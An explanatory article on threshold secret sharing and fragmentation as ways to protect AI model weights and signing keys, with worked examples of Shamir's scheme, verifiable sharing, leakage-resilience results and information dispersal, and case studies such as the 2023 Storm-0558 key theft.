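# Threshold secret sharing and fragmentation for protecting model weights and signing keys

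## What is divided, and what an attacker must collect

Secret sharing and fragmentation are two ways of dividing valuable data among several holders, so that a thief who robs one holder does not get all of it. Secret sharing dates from the late 1970s, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed it for safeguarding encryption keys. Designers of storage systems adopted fragmentation as a security measure in the 1980s. Either method can protect the weights of an AI model or the signing keys that companies use to vouch for software and user identities, but the two methods give different kinds of protection.

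A safe has the code 482913, and its owner wants two people to be able to open it only together. She could give 482 to one and 913 to the other. Or she could add a random six-digit number (the mask), such as 730268, to the code and drop the leading 1 from the sum, which leaves 213181. She then gives the mask to one person and the masked code to the other. Together they can restore the dropped 1, subtract the mask and open the safe.

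A dishonest holder of 482 has 1,000 codes left to try, which takes under 17 minutes at one try a second, compared with eleven and a half days for all 1,000,000. A dishonest holder of 213181 still has all 1,000,000 to try, because for each possible code exactly one mask would have produced 213181, and the owner was equally likely to draw any mask. The other holder is no better off, since the owner drew the mask without reference to the code, and a faster computer would not help either of them narrow the possibilities.

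Each mask can be used for only one code, because anyone who subtracts one masked code from another that uses the same mask gets the difference between the original codes. Each person also has to keep six digits when three would have been enough. The extra storage doesn't matter for a safe code, but it becomes a burden for a one-terabyte file.

### Terms

The *secret* is the signing key, encryption key or model weights that need protecting. A *custodian* is a person, organisation or machine that holds one piece of the secret. The mask and the masked code are *shares*, pieces that reveal nothing about the secret until someone combines enough of them. The halves 482 and 913 are *fragments*, pieces cut directly from the secret, so each contains part of it and secrecy is not guaranteed.

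A *t-of-n threshold* divides a secret into n shares so that any t of them recover it and any t−1 reveal nothing about it. The masked code is a 2-of-2 threshold. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, the owner can still recover the secret if two custodians lose their shares, and two custodians who pool their shares to steal the secret learn nothing about it. Simple masking works only when every share is needed, but Shamir's scheme, which hides the secret in a polynomial, allows any t up to n.

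A scheme has *perfect secrecy* if a thief with fewer pieces than the threshold learns nothing about the secret. Formally, for every possible secret s and every set of pieces p below the threshold, P(secret = s | p) = P(secret = s). If each code had a one-in-a-million chance of being the secret before the theft, it has the same chance afterward. *Computational secrecy* is weaker. Suppose a thief steals a long file encrypted with a 128-bit key. Almost certainly only one of the 2^128 possible keys decrypts the file to anything sensible, so the thief has enough information to identify the key. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and testing them all at 10^18 a second would take about ten trillion years. The file stays protected only as long as nobody finds a faster way to break the cipher.

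*Data protection by means of fragmentation in various different distributed storage systems* (Kapusta and Memmi, 2017) places a third level below these two, where an incomplete set of pieces reveals some of the content. The halved safe code belongs at this level. *Information dispersal* mostly belongs there too, because it codes data into n pieces, any k of which restore the data, with no guarantee about how much fewer than k pieces reveal.

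In their survey, Kapusta and Memmi, like other authors, count Shamir's scheme as a kind of fragmentation and call every piece a fragment, regardless of how well it hides the secret. A thief's chances depend on that difference in secrecy, so *fragmentation* here means only dividing a secret into fragments and storing or sending them separately.

### Signing keys, and what one stolen copy permits

A signing key is a short piece of data. Keys for elliptic-curve signatures are typically 32 bytes long, and a stored RSA key, an older type, is one or two thousand bytes. A program combines the key with a message to produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The check shows that the signer had the key, but not whether the signer was its owner or someone who copied it.

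A single copy of a signing key can give an attacker access to many accounts. In May and June 2023, a hacking group with links to the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used one to read mail in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. Microsoft's login system issues each user a token, in effect a signed statement that the bearer is that user, and the mail servers admit anyone who presents a valid one. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign such tokens, so it could write its own. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. This account comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US inquiry that interviewed 20 organisations.

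Microsoft's own mistakes made this worse. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens let it open accounts at ministries and companies too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put that off, and in the same year it stopped replacing its consumer keys after an outage linked to the manual replacement procedure. State Department staff, rather than Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. They saw anomalies in access to their mail on 15 June 2023, and the next day an alert they had written themselves produced several warnings. The alert used a log that came only with a premium licence.

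Microsoft cancelled the key in late June and almost immediately saw the group go back to phishing for access to the same mailboxes, which suggests that the cancellation worked.

As of March 2024, when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work, nobody outside the group knew how the key got out. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump (a snapshot of a program's memory after a failure), and that the group could have reached the dump through an engineer's account it had compromised in 2021. Microsoft later conceded that it had found no dump containing the key, and the link between the two intrusions remains unproven. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let key material leave the secure signing environment.

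Whether dividing the key would have helped depends on which hypothesis is right. If the group copied the key from storage, dividing it among custodians would have forced the group to steal from several places. If the key leaked from the memory of a machine that was signing with it, dividing the stored copy would have changed nothing, because that machine had the whole key. In either case, dividing the key would not have fixed the faulty token check or the two-year delay in retiring the key.

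### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, arranged in layers of large matrices. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. To use the model, an operator must load the weights into the memory of accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), and a model of that size needs several chips.

Much of the current discussion of weight theft goes back to a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes, though its figure for GPT-4 was an outsider's estimate from a 2023 interview. It concentrated on weights rather than training data or source code because weights condense everything expensive about a model into one file. Reported training costs were $78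 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file avoids those costs, but still needs hardware to run the model and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

An attacker who copies the weights also escapes the developer's control. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, pointed out that whoever has the weights can remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that nobody can then decide who uses the model or for what. A developer cannot revoke a copied model, whereas Microsoft could revoke its signing key and make every later forgery worthless. RAND, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, counted one case, arguably two, in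 which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

The size of model weights helps the defender. Sending a terabyte out of a building over a 100-megabit-per-second line takes about 22 hours, long enough for someone to notice, while a 32-byte key fits in a single network packet or on a slip of paper. But size offers little protection if nobody is monitoring. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with overly broad permissions.

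Keys and weights also differ in how useful a piece is to an attacker. A key is a random-looking number, and mathematics determines what part of it a thief needs. Weights have internal structure, so a fragment may be an identifiable component of the model. RAND left open whether a portion of the weights would be useful to an attacker, and called for more research on attacks that extract weights.

### How an attacker collects the pieces

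RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights and found real-world precedents for most of them. Nearly all also apply to shares and fragments. The most obvious is to break into the place where a custodian keeps a piece, either over the network or physically. Neither has to be expensive. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer sells for $180, and a data facility in Chicago was broken into four times in two years. In the last break-in, the robbers incapacitated the guard.

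A forgotten complete copy is probably a bigger risk to a divided secret than a break-in, because an attacker who finds one doesn't need to collect the pieces. RAND's list includes backups, leftover training checkpoints and a researcher's temporary copy. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

The *dealer*, who holds the whole secret at the start, makes the shares and sends them to the custodians, who return them when the owner needs the secret. An attacker who taps the dealer's line could read every share unless each is encrypted in transit. Eavesdroppers can also pick up electrical, radio or acoustic emissions from the equipment. According to RAND, many consider it infeasible to steal a full set of weights that way because too little information leaks, but researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside the room with equipment that cost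 about $3,000. An attacker who faces encrypted weights may therefore go after the key instead.

An attacker can also recruit or coerce the custodians. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide both who he is and what he wants. A loyal employee who would report an open bribe may therefore not report him. An employee who finds the company too secretive hears a story about transparency, while one who thinks AI is moving too fast hears about a plan to slow it down. Because a recruiter can tailor his story to each custodian, choosing custodians with different loyalties is less of a safeguard than it seems. States can also use force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Five custodians in one country offer little more protection than one against that kind of attacker.

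The same goes for custodians who depend on one supplier. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ breached Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and gained access to 366 of them. With a threshold of three, an attacker needs three separate thefts only if the custodians have no such weak point in common.

Attackers can also take years to collect shares. According to RAND, most intrusions by state-level groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Researchers have tracked one group, Storm-0558, for more than two decades. Google connects it to the group behind a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and behind the 2011 theft of secret keys for SecurID login tokens. Such a group can defeat a 3-of-5 threshold with fixed shares by stealing one share every few years, even if the first custodian has since tightened his security. Stolen shares lose their value only if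 the owner replaces all the shares with new ones that do not combine with the old, a procedure called *share refresh*.

The amount of labour this takes is also changing. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concludes from 2026 test results that AI agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks on their own. If so, attacking five custodians at once may no longer require five skilled teams, though bribery and burglary still require people.

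### Stored, moving and in use

The two custodians still have to combine their numbers to open the safe. When they do, whoever stands at the keypad can see the code, and a camera above it can record it. Dividing the code protects it only while the numbers stay in their separate drawers, before anyone uses them.

Every secret is at different times *stored*, *moving* and *in use*. Division protects it as intended while it is stored. While it is moving, the protection depends on whether the pieces take separate routes or share a line that someone can tap. While it is in use, it is normally whole again in some machine's memory, and a thief who controls that machine can take it without obtaining any pieces from the custodians.

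There are ways around this for a signing key. A *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device, signs without releasing the key, and a *threshold signature* is computed directly from the shares, so no machine ever assembles the key. Model weights are harder to protect. RAND recommends using confidential computing, where it is available, to run the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a processor mode that isolates code and data from the machine's operator, but the weights are still whole inside it. A commercial model also has to answer requests around the clock, so complete copies are always in accelerator memory. Dividing the stored file therefore protects backups and models out of service, but not the running copies.

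## How threshold secret sharing works

The masking that divided the safe code between two people works for any number of custodians, as long as all of them take part in recovering the secret. Computers usually mask with XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. XOR works like addition without carrying, and applying the same mask twice restores the original.

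Suppose the secret is 1011 and there are three custodians. The dealer draws two random strings, say 0110 and 1100, and gives one to each of the first two custodians. The third share is the XOR of the secret with both strings, which is 0001. XORing all three shares recovers 1011. Two custodians who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret, for the same reason as with the safe code.

XOR sharing has an n-of-n threshold, so losing one share means losing the secret. A dealer who wants a 3-of-5 threshold could make a separate XOR sharing for each of the ten possible groups of three. Each custodian belongs to six of those groups and would therefore have to keep six shares.

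XOR sharing by groups soon requires too many shares to be practical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle from a combinatorics textbook, in which eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. XOR sharing leads to the same two numbers, since eleven people form 462 groups of six and each person belongs to 252 of them. Shamir's scheme gives each scientist a single share, no longer than the secret.

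### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's scheme sets the secret as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives each custodian one other point on the curve. If the curve is a parabola, any three custodians can recover the secret, because three points determine a parabola. Two custodians can't, because some parabola runs through their two points and any given height on the axis.

To set up a t-of-n threshold, the dealer does the following:

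1. Write the secret as a whole number s, and pick a prime p larger than n and larger than any value the secret could have.
2. Draw t−1 coefficients a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ independently and uniformly from the numbers 0 to p−1.
3. Form the polynomial f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹.
4. Give custodian i the value f(i).

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so the dealer keeps only the remainder after division by p. The prime and the custodians' numbers are public. George Blakley published an independent scheme in the same year, in which each share describes a plane and the secret is a coordinate of the point where the planes meet.

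For a 3-of-5 threshold with the secret 42 and the prime 97, suppose the dealer draws the coefficients 10 and 5. The polynomial is f(x) = 42 + 10x + 5x².

| Custodian | f(x) in ordinary arithmetic | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 82 | 82 |
| 3 | 117 | 20 |
| 4 | 162 | 65 |
| 5 | 217 | 23 |

Any three custodians can recover f(0), which is the secret, as a weighted sum of their shares. The weight for custodian i is the product of j/(j−i) over the other custodians j in the group, a formula known as Lagrange interpolation. If custodians 1, 3 and 5 meet, the weight for custodian 1 is (3 × 5)/(2 × 4), or 15/8. Fractions also have a meaning modulo 97. Since 8 × 85 = 680, which is one more than 7 × 97, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 85. The weight is therefore 15 × 85 = 1,275, which leaves a remainder of 14. In the same way the weights for custodians 3 and 5 come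 to 23 and 61. Then

14 × 57 + 23 × 20 + 61 × 23 = 2,661 = 27 × 97 + 42,

and the remainder is the secret. Custodians 2, 3 and 4 get the same answer with the weights 6, −8 and 3. The weights depend only on who is present, so anyone can work them out in advance.

Shamir recommended setting n = 2t−1, as here, so that the secret can be recovered after t−1 shares are lost and stays hidden even if a thief copies t−1 of the remaining shares. A dealer who has kept the polynomial can add a sixth custodian by issuing the share f(6) = 88, without changing the others. Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally and requires three executives for each signature. If the president gets three shares and each vice-president two, the president can sign alone, and a vice-president needs only one other executive.

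### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose a thief has stolen the shares of custodians 1 and 3, which are 57 and 20. The thief cannot rule out a secret of 43, because the polynomial 43 + 41x + 70x² also gives 57 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 3, modulo 97. The secret could also be 0, because 0 + 66x + 88x² gives the same two shares. For any secret 42 + d, exactly one pair of coefficients fits the stolen shares: 10 + 31d for x and 5 + 65d for x², modulo 97.

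The dealer chose the two coefficients from 97 × 97 = 9,409 equally likely pairs. For each candidate secret, exactly one pair produces the thief's two shares, so the chance of producing them was 1 in 9,409 whatever the secret was. The shares give the thief no reason to think any candidate more or less likely than before, even if he already suspected 42. The scheme therefore has perfect secrecy.

The argument is the same for any threshold. A thief's t−1 shares and a candidate secret make t points, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most t−1 passes through t points. Interpolation finds one such polynomial. There can't be a second, because the difference between the two would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most t−1 with t zeros, which is impossible. The proof holds however much computing power the thief has.

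It also shows why shares can't be shorter than the secret. The thief with 57 and 20 knows that the secret equals 94 + 61y modulo 97, where y is custodian 5's share. As y runs from 0 to 96, the secret takes each of its 97 possible values once. If the dealer had used shorter shares with only 50 possible values, the thief could rule out at least 47 of the 97 possible secrets. So in any scheme with perfect secrecy, whether or not it uses polynomials, the last share needed must have at least as many possible values as the secret. This requires little storage for a 32-byte key, whose five shares take up 160 bytes, but five shares of a model's weights would take up at least five times as much space as the weights themselves.

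Shamir suggested cutting a long secret into blocks and sharing each block separately, which avoids the need for a huge prime. He calculated that 16-bit arithmetic was enough for up to 64,000 shares. Each block needs its own fresh random coefficients, so a 3-of-5 scheme needs random data twice as long as the secret.

### What the proof assumes

The arithmetic has to take place in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The remainders modulo a prime form such a field. Ordinary whole numbers do not, and using them would leak information about the secret. Custodian 2's share would be s + 2a₁ + 4a₂ = 82, and because 2a₁ + 4a₂ is even, he would know that the secret is even too. Custodian 1, whose share is 57, would know that the secret is at most 57 if the coefficients can't be negative. Working modulo 97 prevents both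 leaks, because 2a₁ can then leave any remainder, odd or even, and sums wrap around. A modulus of 96 would still let custodian 2 learn whether the secret is even, because 96 is itself even. Many programs use a field of 256 elements instead of the remainders modulo a prime, which lets them share a secret one byte at a time, with XOR as addition.

The dealer must choose new coefficients uniformly at random each time he shares a secret. If he uses the same coefficients for two secrets, each custodian can subtract one of his shares from the other and get the difference between the secrets, just as with a reused mask. A subtler mistake is to require a₂ to be nonzero because the polynomial is described as having "degree 2". The thief with 57 and 20 could then rule out 27, because the only polynomial that fits 27 and both shares is the straight line 27 + 30x. Ruling out one value in 97 reveals little,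 but if the dealer repeatedly shares the same secret this way and the thief sees two shares each time, the thief eventually rules out every value except 42.

Each custodian also needs a different evaluation point, and none of the points may be zero, because f(0) is the secret. Both requirements apply modulo p, so with the prime 97, a custodian numbered 97 would receive the secret itself, and custodians 1 and 98 would hold the same share. In 2021 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that a threshold-signature library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and most of the active projects derived from it did not check these points properly. The consequences ranged from crashing other participants' machines to obtaining the secret key.

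Software that combines shares can leak information about them even when the mathematics is correct. HashiCorp Vault, a program in which companies store passwords and keys, starts up locked, and in its standard configuration several operators have to enter Shamir shares to unlock it. In 2023 HashiCorp disclosed that Vault's code for combining shares looked up values in precomputed tables. How long a lookup takes depends on what the processor has in its cache (a small, fast memory), so an attacker with access to the same machine who observed many unlocking operations could narrow the search for the shares. The attack was difficult, and HashiCorp fixed the code.

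Finally, the proof assumes an honest dealer. It doesn't rule out that the dealer kept a copy of the secret or used a poor random number generator, and it doesn't guarantee that the shares lie on a single polynomial. If they don't, custodians 1, 3 and 5 could recover one secret and custodians 2, 3 and 4 another, and they may not discover this until they need the key years later.

### False shares

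In 1986 Martin Tompa and Heather Woll pointed out that a custodian who lies about his share can learn the true secret while the others get a wrong one. Suppose custodians 1, 3 and 5 meet, and custodian 5 announces 58 instead of 23. The group computes 14 × 57 + 23 × 20 + 61 × 58, which is 43 modulo 97. Custodian 5 raised his share by 35, and 61 × 35 is 1 modulo 97, so he knows that the result is too high by 1. He subtracts 1 to get the true secret, 42, while the two honest custodians are left with 43.

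A cheater who knows which participants will be present can predict how far a false share will shift the result, even without knowing their shares. To prevent this, Tompa and Woll chose the evaluation points at random and kept them secret along with the shares. They also left most values of the field unused, so that a wrong result would almost always be a value that is not a legitimate secret.

A signing key has a simpler test, because the recovered key has to match the public key. But the test comes too late if custodian 5 has already heard the other two shares. Having all five custodians announce their shares helps to find the liar. If one share is false, the four true ones lie on a single polynomial of degree at most 2, and no other four do. With two false shares, this no longer works reliably.

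*Verifiable secret sharing*, which Benny Chor, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Baruch Awerbuch introduced in 1985, lets custodians check their shares as soon as they receive them. Paul Feldman's version of 1987 is the easiest to follow. It relies on a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working backward to the exponent is not feasible. The dealer publishes a number g and, for each coefficient of the polynomial, g raised to the power of that coefficient. For a 3-of-5 threshold these *commitments* are

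C₀ = gˢ, C₁ = g^a₁, C₂ = g^a₂,

and custodian i accepts his share f(i) only if

g^f(i) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²).

The check works because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to s + a₁i + a₂i². In the running example, the dealer can take g = 16 and multiply modulo 389. The powers of 16 then repeat every 97 steps, which matches the shares' arithmetic modulo 97. The commitments are C₀ = 25, C₁ = 216 and C₂ = 221. Custodian 3 computes 16²⁰ = 365 from his share and 25 × 216³ × 221⁹ = 365 from the commitments, so his share is good. When custodian 5 announces 58, the others compute 16⁵⁸ = 335 but get 113 from the commitments, so they know custodian 5 is lying.

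They can then call in custodian 2 or 4 and recover the right secret. But custodian 5, who lied, has already heard two true shares and holds a third, which is enough to recover the secret too. Verification therefore protects the group against a wrong result but doesn't keep the secret from the liar. To do that, the custodians would have to keep their shares from one another, for instance by entering them separately into a machine they all trust.

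With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all 97 exponents until 16 to that power gives 25. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where no known method of finding the secret is feasible on ordinary computers. Even so, gˢ determines s, so Feldman's scheme offers computational rather than perfect secrecy. For an elliptic-curve signing key, publishing C₀ reveals nothing new, because the public key is already gˢ in the notation used here. But if a secret is short or guessable, an attacker can test each guess against C₀.

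Torben Pedersen restored perfect secrecy in 1991. In his scheme, the dealer draws a second random polynomial r(x), with coefficients b₀, b₁ and b₂, and uses a second public number h. Each commitment becomes g^aⱼ × h^bⱼ, with a₀ = s, and each custodian receives both f(i) and r(i). Each custodian checks that g^f(i) × h^r(i) equals the same product of commitments as in Feldman's scheme. The second polynomial masks the first, so the commitments fit every possible secret equally well. However, the check now relies on a computational assumption, because a dealer who could express h as a power of g could hand out inconsistent shares that pass it.

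The difference could matter for a value that must stay secret for decades, because a large quantum computer could work out the exponents in either scheme. Someone who had recorded Feldman's commitments could then compute the secret from them. With Pedersen's, a future dealer could use the computer to cheat, but it would reveal nothing about secrets that dealers had shared earlier. In both schemes, the dealer still knows the secret.

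### Learning a little of every share

The secrecy proof assumes an attacker who has some shares in full and knows nothing about the rest. Timing attacks, like the one on Vault, and measurements of power consumption can instead reveal a little information about every share.

XOR sharing fails against an attacker who can choose what leaks from each share. The last bits of the shares 0110, 1100 and 0001 are 0, 0 and 1, and their XOR is 1, the last bit of the secret 1011. Shamir's scheme has the same weakness in a binary field, such as the one with 256 elements. When a share is multiplied by a fixed weight in that field, each bit of the result is the XOR of certain bits of the share. With a 3-of-5 threshold, every bit of the secret is therefore the XOR of three bits, one computed from each of three shares, so the attacker can learn one bit of each secret byte from three leaked bits.

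With many custodians, one bit from each share can be enough to determine the whole secret. This result comes from storage research on Reed-Solomon coding, which stores a file as values of a polynomial on many machines. When a machine fails, the usual repair is to download t complete values, work out the polynomial and recompute the missing value. *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes* (Guruswami and Wootters, 2015) showed that one bit from each surviving machine is enough if the machines use every element of a binary field as an evaluation point and t is at most half their number.

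This saving for storage engineers also gives attackers a way to break secret sharing, because the secret is the value at the point 0, and recovering it is the same task as repairing a machine at that point. *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes over Prime Fields via Exponential Sums* (2024) states the equivalence in general terms, and *On the Leakage of Massey Secret Sharing Schemes under Linear Computations* (2026) interprets Guruswami and Wootters's result in the same way. With 255 custodians and a threshold of 128, an attacker would normally need 128 one-byte shares, or 1,024 bits, to recover one byte of the secret, but this method reduces that to 255 bits.

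The method uses a function called the trace, tr(β) = β + β² + β⁴ + … + β¹²⁸, which turns every element of the 256-element field into a single bit and respects addition. For every field element ζ,

tr(ζs) = Σ tr(ζα) × tr(f(α)/α),

where the sum runs over the custodians' evaluation points α. Each custodian leaks only the bit tr(f(α)/α), and the attacker can compute tr(ζα) himself. The leaked bits are the same for every ζ, so he can reuse them. Eight suitable choices of ζ give him eight independent bits about s, which is all of it. The formula holds because tr(ζx)/x is a polynomial of degree 127. Its product with f has degree at most 254, and the values of any such polynomial add up to zero over the whole field.

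This particular result doesn't apply to five custodians, if only because five bits can't determine a byte. Part of the secret can still leak, as the three leaked bits above showed.

Prime fields resist leakage better, but only with many custodians. Multiplication modulo a prime involves carrying and wrapping around, which destroys the simple relation between bits of the shares and bits of the secret. Suppose a dealer splits a secret between two people, giving them random shares that add up to it modulo 97, and each person leaks only whether his share is below 49. If the secret is 48, the two answers always agree. If it is 0, they agree in only one case out of 97. An attacker who knows that the secret is one of these two values can therefore nearly always tell which, and a larger prime makes him even more certain. With three shares, the answers no longer identify the secret so reliably, though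 they still make one value more likely than the other.

Fabrice Benhamouda, Akshay Degwekar, Yuval Ishai and Tal Rabin made this question precise in 2018. They let the attacker choose any yes-or-no question about each share, possibly a different one for each custodian, and asked how well the answers distinguish one secret from another. They measured this by statistical distance, which is half the sum of |P(outcome) − Q(outcome)| over all possible sets of answers, where P and Q are the probabilities under the two secrets. The distance is 0 if the answers are useless and 1 if they always identify the secret. In the example with 48 and 0, it is 96/97.

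Benhamouda and colleagues proved that in a prime field this distance becomes negligible as the number of custodians, n, grows, if the threshold is at least 0.907n, or about 91 of every 100 custodians. According to Nguyen's *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026), later papers lowered 0.907 to 0.8675, 0.85, 0.78, 0.69 and finally 0.668.

A high threshold helps because any t−1 shares are independent of one another and of the secret. The attacker must combine answers from at least t custodians to get any signal, and each additional answer weakens that signal by some factor. A lower threshold also gives him more combinations to choose from. The early proofs added up the strength of all these signals as if they could never cancel. Hemanta Maji and colleagues showed that such a sum can't prove security when the threshold is below half the number of custodians, even for the specific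 question of whether a share is a perfect square modulo p.

In 2026 two independent proofs of leakage resilience brought the required threshold below one half by counting the combinations more carefully and accounting for cancellation. Nguyen's proof reaches 1/2 − 10⁻¹⁴ of the custodians, which is still one half in practice. Sun and Wootters (2026), in *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*, prove resilience for some unspecified constant below half. Zhang, Wang and Kong (2026), in *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience*, then lowered the threshold to 0.489, the best result so far that holds for every choice of evaluation points. Benhamouda and colleagues conjectured that any fixed positive fraction is enough for leakage resilience. This is still open, for instance at one third, although another 2026 result proves it for almost all choices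 of evaluation points, under restrictions on the size of the field. The conjecture can't be extended to all thresholds that shrink relative to n, because Jesper Buus Nielsen and Mark Simkin found an attack that works once the threshold falls to about n/log n.

Sun and Wootters prove that leaking any fixed number of bits per share is also tolerable when the threshold is above half the number of custodians. *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes over Prime Fields via Exponential Sums* describes attacks that need only a constant number of bits per share in prime fields, so with many custodians those attacks can work only at thresholds of about half or lower. Nguyen's bound allows the number of leaked bits to grow with the number of custodians, n. For a threshold of (1/2 + δ)n, it allows (δ/24) × log₂ n bits per share, rounded down. Apart from the constant, this is close to the best possible, since an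 attack by Katharina Boudgoust and Mark Simkin needs only about log₂ t bits from each share.

But the constant makes the formula useless for real custodians. With a threshold of 60 per cent, δ is 0.1, and the formula allows a single bit of leakage only when there are at least 2²⁴⁰ custodians. The one-bit results are also limited, because they hold only for "sufficiently large" n and do not specify how large. A 3-of-5 threshold has a ratio of 0.6, which is above 0.489, but no theorem here specifies how much five custodians can safely leak, and the two-person example suggests that it is not much.

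An attacker may also combine leakage with theft. Zhang and colleagues note that each stolen share lowers both the threshold and the number of custodians by one in the scheme he still has to attack. If he has 25 shares of a 60-of-100 threshold, he faces a 35-of-75 threshold, and the ratio has fallen from 0.6 to 0.47, below the proven range. If he has two shares of a 3-of-5 threshold, he faces a 1-of-3, and any information leaked about a remaining share is equally information about the secret. The thief who holds 57 and 20 knows that the secret is 94 + 61y, where y is custodian 5's share. If he learns whether that share is odd or even, his 97 candidates fall to 48 or 49. Share refresh makes such leaks harder to accumulate when they come from different custodians at different times, but it does not help against an attacker who can collect leakage from all of them at once.

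## How fragmentation works and what its protection rests on

Under a 3-of-5 threshold, Shamir's scheme turns a one-terabyte file into five terabytes of shares. Fragmentation avoids most of that extra storage because the custodians receive pieces of the file itself.

### Cutting, scattering and shuffling

The simplest way to fragment a file is to cut it up and store the parts at different sites. Each part doesn't have to be a consecutive stretch of the file. The owner of the safe code 482913 could halve it into 482 and 913, or deal the digits alternately into 421 and 893. Dealing breaks up words and other recognisable passages, but a dishonest holder has the same number of codes to try either way.

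Delta-4, one of the first storage systems designed to withstand break-ins, combined fragmentation with encryption. As Kapusta and Memmi describe it, the system cut a file into pages of equal size, encrypted each page and distributed the encrypted bytes one at a time among several fragments. It then broadcast copies of the fragments to all the storage sites, and a pseudo-random rule determined which fragments each site kept. The system used a secret key to generate the fragments' names, so a thief who collected every fragment of a file would still have had to work out their order.

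Fragments of one file are usually the same length, which helps a thief who has raided several sites work out which ones belong together. A system can prevent this by using one fragment size for all files and padding the short ones.

A sender can also transmit fragments separately, for example with five couriers or over five network paths. To get the whole file, an eavesdropper has to be on all five routes when the fragments pass, whereas a thief stealing stored fragments can come back for any he missed.

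Kapusta and Memmi call methods like these bitwise, because they treat a file as a string of bits. Structurewise methods split data according to its meaning. For example, a hospital could keep its patients' names on its own server and rent cheap storage for the diagnoses. Anyone at the storage company can then read the diagnoses, so the patients' privacy depends on whether that person can match them to names by other means.

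Shuffling hides the order of the pieces, but an attacker who can see whether two pieces fit together, as with scraps of a torn letter, doesn't have to try every order. With 34 pieces, he needs at most 34 × 33 = 1,122 comparisons to find out which piece follows which. *A Fast Fragmentation Algorithm For Data Protection In a Multi-Cloud Environment* (Kapusta and Memmi, 2018) compares the 34!, or about 2.95 × 10^38, possible orders with the 3.4 × 10^38 keys of a 128-bit cipher. This makes shuffling look stronger than it is, because someone who tests cipher keys can't tell a nearly correct key from any other wrong one, and so can't narrow the search in the same way.

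Kapusta and Memmi's algorithm makes such matching harder by encoding the pieces before shuffling them. The encoding of each piece depends on pieces held by another storage provider. However, this means that secrecy depends largely on the encoding. Statistical tests found no patterns in the output, but Kapusta and Memmi left a deeper analysis to future work.

### Information dispersal

If an owner cuts up a file and stores each piece at a different site, part of the file is lost when one site fails. Extra copies prevent this but take up a lot of space. Michael Rabin's *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989) introduced a method that needs less space. It codes a file of length L into n pieces of length L/k, any k of which restore the file. The pieces take up (n/k) × L in total, so a terabyte coded into five pieces, any three of which restore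 it, needs 1.67 terabytes.

The method multiplies the file by a public matrix. Suppose the file consists of the numbers 42, 10 and 5, and the arithmetic is again modulo 97.

| Site | Row of the matrix | Calculation | Piece (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 42 + 10 + 5 = 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 42 + 20 + 20 = 82 | 82 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 9 | 42 + 30 + 45 = 117 | 20 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 16 | 42 + 40 + 80 = 162 | 65 |
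| 5 | 1, 5, 25 | 42 + 50 + 125 = 217 | 23 |

Any three pieces give three equations for the three unknown numbers, and these equations always have exactly one solution.

The pieces are the same five numbers that Shamir's scheme produced for the secret 42. In that scheme, 10 and 5 were random numbers used only to hide the 42, but here they are part of the file, so no randomness protects it. A thief with the pieces 57 and 20 can narrow 912,673 possible files down to 97. If he also knows that files of this type always begin with 42, he can work out the 10 and the 5, which in Shamir's scheme would have been meaningless coefficients.

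Even a single piece lets its holder test a guess at the file. If the operator of site 1 suspects that the file is 42, 10, 5, he can add the numbers and check whether he gets 57. A wrong guess passes this test about once in 97 times, but a real file has thousands of such blocks, so a wrong guess at the whole file will almost certainly fail on at least one of them.

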